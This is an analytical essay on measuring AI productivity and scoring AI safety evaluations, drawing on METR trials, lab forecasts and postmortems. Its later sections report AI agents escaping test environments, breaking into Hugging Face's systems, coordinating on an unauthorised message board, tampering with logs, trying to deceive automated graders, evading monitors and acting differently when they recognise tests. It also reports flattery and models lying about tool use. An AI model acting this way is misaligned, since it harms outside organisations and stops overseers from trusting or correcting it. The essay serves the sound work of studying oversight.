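The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. The measured slowdown is lower than 34% because it corrects for this.

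Hindsight bias does not explain the developers' mistake, because nobody had told them the result. Their forecast differed from the measured effect by 43 percentage points, and many hours of experience brought their estimate only four points closer.

The developers were wrong even about the direction of AI's effect, most likely because they never saw the comparison they were trying to judge. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in two hours does not find out how long the same bug would have taken without it. The developers did find out how long each task took, and they were much better at predicting that. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, so they could rank their tasks by length fairly well.

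The screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt faster. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting, checking its output and showing no activity on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may think easier work took less time than it did. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were giving up speed for ease, so this explanation remains a guess.

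The developers logged their own times, so the measurement was also a self-report. It was a much easier one, though, because they only had to write down how long they had just spent on something. The researchers compared some logs with the recordings, and other ways of measuring the outcome showed a similar slowdown.

The trial is a poor guide to AI's effect on programmers in general. The developers knew their code intimately, and their projects averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues found that both factors probably contributed to the slowdown, and they warned against applying the result to other settings or later tools. The gap between the developers' estimates of AI's effect and the measured effect is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the same people and the same work.

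### What METR found with newer tools

AI has improved so much since early 2025 that the 19% slowdown is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

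METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, partly because developers' beliefs about AI affected which tasks it could measure. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

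Developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% for tasks on which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The evidence is weak because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that produced a large difference, and gave no margin of error.

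In spring 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced, meaning how much more useful work they did (METR, 2026). The two can differ greatly. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an attractive data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the display hardly matters. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

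METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which developers were slower with AI. The survey and the trial involved different people and different questions, so the survey estimate could still be correct.

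METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both beliefs and experimental measurements from the same people on the same scale. Nobody can therefore say whether users of current tools overestimate their speed, or by how much.

Estimates for AI labs rely on indirect evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a standard economic model of how coding and other work combine:

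Gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code) ^ (share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in lines of code implies a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that AI helps only with code and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. The second assumption is doubtful, because developers in the 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI made code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase would be about 4.4 times and the gain about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, compared with a median of 4 in Anthropic's survey of its own staff. The self-reports are again higher, but here the lower figure comes from a model rather than a measurement.

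METR has also tried to estimate how fast Anthropic as a whole is improving its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. This differs from individual productivity because a lab's progress also depends on its computing power.

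METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design in which nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back awkward ones. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it cannot measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

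### When people judge themselves well

Some groups, such as weather forecasters and expert bridge players, judge their own accuracy well. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, asked players how likely they were to make their contracts, and the players learned the results a few minutes later. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while less experienced players were overconfident.

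In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. When they put it at nearly 90%, X-rays confirmed the disease in only about one patient in five. Some of this overestimation may have been deliberate caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The doctors also had worse feedback than forecasters get. A patient who recovers may never come back, and if the doctor prescribed antibiotics, the recovery does not show whether the diagnosis was right.

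Forecasters and bridge players answer the same kind of narrow question hundreds of times, each time about an event that will soon happen or not. They learn the result every time, and they have no say in what counts as rain or a made contract. Zell and Krizan's synthesis is consistent with this, since self-ratings agreed better with performance when they concerned a specific skill and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored.

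Experience is much less useful without such feedback. The developers in METR's first trial had years of practice on their own projects, but they had no way to tell whether they were getting faster with Cursor, and METR found no clear sign that they did over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it.

Knowing about past errors may make self-ratings more accurate. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value from AI of any group in its 2026 survey. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have lowered their answers because of it. METR weakly leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate, but they could have overcorrected, or their work could have suited AI less.

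People also rate themselves more accurately when they expect someone to check. Mabe and West found higher correlations in studies where participants knew that the researchers would compare their self-ratings with a test or another person's judgment. But World Bank evaluators still disagreed with about one rating in six in 2019 and 2020, even though the Bank's teams know that an evaluator will review every completion report.

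## Scoring a safety evaluation after the model is in use

Labs rarely get feedback on a safety evaluation as clear as a weather forecaster gets on a forecast. Once a model is in use, they see only some of the harm it does. Before scoring an old evaluation, a reviewer has to decide what would make it correct.

### From test result to outcome

Suppose a lab tests a model's hacking skills before release. The lab's reasoning and the later review of it both depend on four statements, any of which can be false.

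| Statement | How it can go wrong | How to check it later |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve only 5% of the test tasks | Testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or it held back | Repeat the test with better methods |
| It cannot carry out a serious attack | The tasks were unlike real attacks | See what skilled users get it to do |
| Releasing it will not lead to serious harm | Safeguards fail, or more people attack than expected | Count attempted and successful attacks |
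| No serious harm occurred | Nobody looked, or nobody traced an attack to the model | Measure how many incidents the search would find |

Meta once reached a true conclusion from a bad test, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Its test of a model's hacking ability was so weak that other researchers, using better methods, raised the model's score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities, so a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would wrongly count the evaluation as a success.

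An accurate score can still mislead. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is probably the better guide to real use, because users can try again and keep the best result.

Some claims cannot be scored because the lab never said what would count against them. OpenAI's model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI judged it just short of the "High" threshold. Stein-Perlman objects that the company did not explain how it reached this judgment or what result would have changed it.

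Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, since a model may fail a test only because the test was poor. They criticise labs for treating the results as an upper bound. To score an old claim that a model lacked an ability, a reviewer should look for later demonstrations of that ability by anyone, including people outside the lab.

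### What a clean record allows

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest rate that fits such a record reasonably well, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%. For n tests:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, and at that rate 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures. The lab would need 100 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to three failures in 100 million uses.

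The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests, and only if the tests are independent. If a lab runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the bound is closer to 3/100 (3%) than to 3/10,000 (0.03%). Attackers make the bound less reliable, because they search for prompts on which the model fails.

For the same reason, a few years without a catastrophe prove little about the risk. After n such years, the exact 95% upper bound on the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Five years without one are therefore compatible with an annual chance as high as 45%. Few people would put the risk anywhere near that, but they need other evidence to justify a lower estimate.

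### Incidents that nobody finds

If a search detects half of all incidents and finds 40, the true number is about 80. If it finds none in n uses, the upper bound on the incident rate is 6/n, twice the 3/n for a search that detects every incident. In general, the bound is 3/(d × n), where d is the share of incidents that the search detects.

Labs can estimate d by planting fake incidents in their records and counting how many the search finds. They can also run two independent searches and compare the results. Suppose the first finds 60 incidents and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the first search's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 100. This estimate is too low if both searches miss the same well-hidden incidents, as two searches for the same keywords would.

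Detection also changes over time. Searching old records again, as Anthropic has done with its past transcripts, can raise the count of incidents even though the model's behavior did not change. A reviewer who compares two periods therefore needs to know how thoroughly the lab searched the records from each.

### GPT-2: false alarm or harm prevented?

A warning is especially hard to score if people act on it. When a lab warns that releasing a model would cause harm and then withholds the model, the harm may not occur, either because the warning was wrong or because the lab heeded it.

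OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment and said it was unsure of the decision, but it gave no probability of harm.

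OpenAI reviewed the experiment that November in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019). It found no strong evidence that people were misusing the model, although outside researchers had adapted it to write extremist propaganda, the kind of use OpenAI had feared.

The search could have missed a lot of misuse, because people could download GPT-2 and run it privately. OpenAI could see much more of what people did with its successor, GPT-3, which ran on the company's own servers. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Political disinformation had been prominent in its early risk assessments, but the misuse it found also included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. These cases suggest that OpenAI was right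 to expect misuse and partly wrong about its form, but they don't show that its warning about GPT-2 was correct, because GPT-3 was a much stronger model.

The two readings of the GPT-2 case predict different evidence:

| Evidence | If the warning was a false alarm | If the delay prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse after the full release | Low everywhere | Low mainly where people had prepared |
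| Use made of the delay | Made little difference to misuse | New detectors or rules stopped some misuse |
| Similar models released without a delay | Little misuse | Noticeable misuse |
| People who tried to misuse GPT-2 | Gave up because it was not useful enough | Gave up because defences stopped them |

Judging by the public record, the worst fears about GPT-2 were probably a false alarm. OpenAI released the full model after a nine-month delay, and no documented wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. Two researchers had also published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, so would-be misusers had an alternative three months before the official release. OpenAI used the delay to develop a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which may have discouraged some abuse. Nobody measured how much spam people wrote with GPT-2 before and after the November release, so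 the fears of smaller harms remain unscored.

Even if the warning was a false alarm, the delay may have been sensible, because OpenAI did not know in February how people would use the model. Faulting the delay only because little went wrong would be outcome bias.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Everyday misbehaviour is easier to score than a warning about misuse, because it happens often enough to count. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts it. Their method extends work on "production evaluations", tests built from real conversations, that OpenAI published in December 2025. It has four steps:

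1. Take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an AI grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They studied the earlier releases retrospectively, but for GPT-5.4 they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before it came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore could not have adjusted either set of predictions to fit the results, but the second set came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the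 model.

These are five of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

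Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The first two forecasts were excellent, but the last was off by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of change. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

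Across three releases, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and any method that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model.

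The researchers' own test gave a similar result. Their forecasts beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better on average. Where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. A lab most needs to know about these larger changes, but it cannot tell in advance where they will occur. The method also did much better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. For large changes in disallowed content across the three releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

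After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its analysis that had made the new method look better than it was. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and the other was a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team corrected both and published the results from each stage, which is good evidence that it was not grading itself leniently.

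The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so if it misses a type of deception, both figures will be too low and may still match perfectly. The data also exclude business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so an accurate forecast for ordinary chats may be weak evidence of how an agent with access to a company's systems will behave.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

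The GPT-5.4 team also searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It calculated that the search should catch any that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the search never misses a problem that appears ten or more times. The only supporting evidence is a retrospective check, which showed that the same kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. Even if the assumption holds, a problem just below the limit could occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

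Simulating more conversations helps only up to a point. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. For example, if a sample contained 100 times the normal share of risky conversations, each failure in them would count as a hundredth of a failure.

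In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the chance was tiny. The highest chance in a set of prompts rises in a regular way as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually dangerous prompt. Extending this trend let them forecast the highest chance in a set up to about a thousand times larger than the one they had tested.

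This method goes further than the 3/n rule, which treats all harmless answers alike, because it distinguishes prompts that come close to producing a harmful answer from those that almost never produce one. But Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of test prompts, not against incidents in real use. Their method would fail if users found a kind of prompt unlike any in the original set.

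### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this doubtful. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. In each group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Reusing real conversations to simulate use therefore removes most of the clues that a model is being tested.

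Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and that change is hard to predict. The AI researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the older Fable 5.1. These are tentative results from a few days' work on one artificial task.

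They still show how awareness could distort a comparison between models. With the extra line, the new model appears to cheat less than a seventh as often as the old one, but without it the figure is about three fifths. A lab that tested only with the extra line would greatly overestimate its progress.

Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model may therefore look more dangerous than it is because it misunderstands the test.

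The error can go in either direction, so a reviewer cannot correct for it by marking every test result down. The lab has to measure the error's effect on each model. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

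### What the UK's findings mean for forecasts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that the problem is growing. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model gave no sign of this thought in the other 4%, which is too few runs for a good comparison. The figure does not show that the model believed it was being evaluated or that it behaved differently.

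AISI, an outside tester, saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. The two explanations imply different forecasts, because better training should carry over to real use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

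AISI's findings also cast doubt on the other half of the comparison, the measurement of what happens in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

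The model escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried to, or about 16% of all runs, because it refused to try in 64% of them. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure is a forecast for ordinary users. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

If monitors catch a smaller share of incidents over time, a lab's forecasts can appear accurate when they are wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of incidents with one model and 40% with the next, while the true number of incidents rises from 100 to 200. The lab will record 80 incidents both times, so a forecast of no change will appear correct.

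The risk is greater for fabricated facts than for misbehaviour that is visible in the reply itself, such as hateful content. OpenAI's grader identifies fabrications partly by checking the model's reasoning for signs that a statement is untrue. A model whose written reasoning reveals less could fabricate facts just as often and score better both before and after release.

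## How AI labs have explained their own incidents

When an AI model misbehaves, the company that built it is usually the first to explain why. Readers can judge the explanation more easily by asking who noticed the problem first, what staff had seen earlier, what cause the company named, and whether later evidence changed the account.

### Two product failures in 2025

In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. On 29 April the company explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

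The second account is better mainly because OpenAI described a decision as well as a technical fault. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some users, but a few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI believed several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check.

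Overruling the testers was less clearly a mistake given what OpenAI knew at the time. That depends on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that then caused no trouble. Even so, the company sensibly concluded that such doubts should be able to block a release even when the measurements look good.

Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025, after Claude had for weeks given some users worse answers than usual. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. It found three separate faults in the systems that run the model. In the worst hour, on 31 August, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

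Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had missed what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed. In December 2024, engineers had met a symptom of one of the three faults and worked around it without finding the cause. Anthropic also wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, in reply to a popular suspicion that it was quietly serving a weaker model at busy times. This claim is much harder for readers to check. The three faults explain the complaints well enough, but they do not prove it.

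In both cases, engineers could test their explanation by reversing a change and seeing whether the problem went away. This is harder when an AI agent spends many hours doing something nobody asked for. The cause may lie in months of training, and much of the evidence is the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

### What OpenAI had seen before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, includes enough dates to reconstruct what staff knew and when.

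| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took it offline and closed the known weaknesses |
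| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to compare evidence with Hugging Face | Linked the intrusion to its own models and stopped the test |

OpenAI made the link 55 days after the sighting in May and 23 days after the June alert. It told the public just one day later. But Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, and OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about it to ask whether OpenAI was a victim.

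In the introduction to its report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. That alert led to the discovery, but the introduction doesn't mention the earlier signs, the May sighting and the June alert. OpenAI also left them out of the timeline at the end of the report, which describes the agents' actions in those weeks minute by minute. It deserves credit for disclosing both in the body of the report, since outsiders could hardly have discovered them.

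OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That is fair for the May sighting, because agents do many odd things in training and this one may not have stood out. By 5 July, though, staff had evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, which was clearly serious even without hindsight. OpenAI responded mainly by treating the problem as a set of weaknesses to repair, and it restarted the tests two days later.

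The report is weakest on how information moved inside the company. OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had already identified the message board. OpenAI does not explain why their finding did not reach those leaders, or who approved the restart. As in other blameless postmortems, the software weaknesses are described in far more detail than the managers' actions. OpenAI says that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing.

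OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI had received alerts before the breach, and the people who handled them let the tests continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule is more relevant to what went wrong than better monitoring is. The claim about monitoring also relies on a case that OpenAI had just studied in detail. To show that the monitor works in general, OpenAI would need to test it on incidents its designers had not seen and report how often it raises false alarms.

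### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI described the incident as "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. Some tasks in the hacking test were impossible, the models had learned to be very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work.

The evidence about impossible tasks is good because OpenAI had a comparison group, which many postmortems lack. The test had 898 tasks, including 700 that models could solve and 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

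The rest of the evidence fits the word "outlier" less well. When OpenAI searched its training records, it found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In at least one run, agents also probed systems outside their task more often, and their unauthorised communication with each other became more serious. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Most of the cheating was minor, such as looking up answers on public websites, and the break-in was extraordinary. But the behaviour behind it had been increasing for some time, and OpenAI measured that increase only after the incident.

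OpenAI adds that the versions it sells have safeguards that these models lacked. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and tools of a released product. This should reassure customers, but it has little bearing on the risk from internal tests, where OpenAI switches off some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

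### Where METR and Redwood Research disagreed with OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report came out on the same day as OpenAI's and ran to 91 pages, compared with OpenAI's 37 (Fortune, 2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

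The two reports agree that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and that an internal research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of limited use.

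The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only after the answers, storing the answers more securely would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to deceive their grader, a lab also has to worry about its other automated graders, including those that check for misbehaviour. OpenAI did acknowledge attempts to deceive the grader, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

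A second difference, about tampering with logs, is harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, or if OpenAI had not observed the same tampering. The alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but anyone investigating an incident from transcripts still needs to know whether the agents could change them.

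METR could not settle this by comparing the reports, because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims. In addition, the agreed period began on 26 June, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but they provide no check on what OpenAI's staff saw in May, why the June alert did not stop the test, or whether the planned fixes are adequate.

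METR's conclusions also depended on which transcripts it received. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way will contain few agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI in total and substantially revised their report after each return visit.

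METR had too much text to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not plainly describe this as deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. METR checked what it could by hand, but the published account may still be too favorable to the agents.

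### Anthropic's search for incidents of its own

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. In each one, a Claude model that was supposed to be attacking a fictional target gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. On 27 July Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

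Anthropic called its review proactive, and it was in the sense that no victim had complained and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. But the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. It started looking after OpenAI published an embarrassing report, so OpenAI's openness probably brought three incidents at Anthropic to light as well as its own.

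Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these runs contained an attack, and four of the six targeted the same organisation, making three incidents in all. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff realised that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found the gap by preparing evidence for an outsider, before METR had examined anything, much as people rate themselves more accurately when they expect someone to check.

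Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 5% standard the result is compatible with a detection rate that low. The cases were also alike, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. A different kind of incident might be much harder to find.

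The size of the search can also make the behaviour look rarer than it is. It appeared in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking test, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differed. Many of Anthropic's runs may have given the model little reason to leave the exercise, and those runs are weak evidence of what it does when it has a reason.

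### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment in the models. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its partner meant that they did. The company argued that the models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of a simulation.

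On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. On 9 September it explained these problems in detail, calling them "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

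The change came largely from a better method. Investigators reran the models from particular points in the transcripts and sometimes edited the evidence the models saw to test whether they would act differently. The results changed the investigators' understanding of all three models that Anthropic studied in depth.

| Model | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The only model that kept attacking after recognising that its target was real | Wrongly assumed that the target was part of the exercise, but attacked much less often when given signs that it lacked permission |
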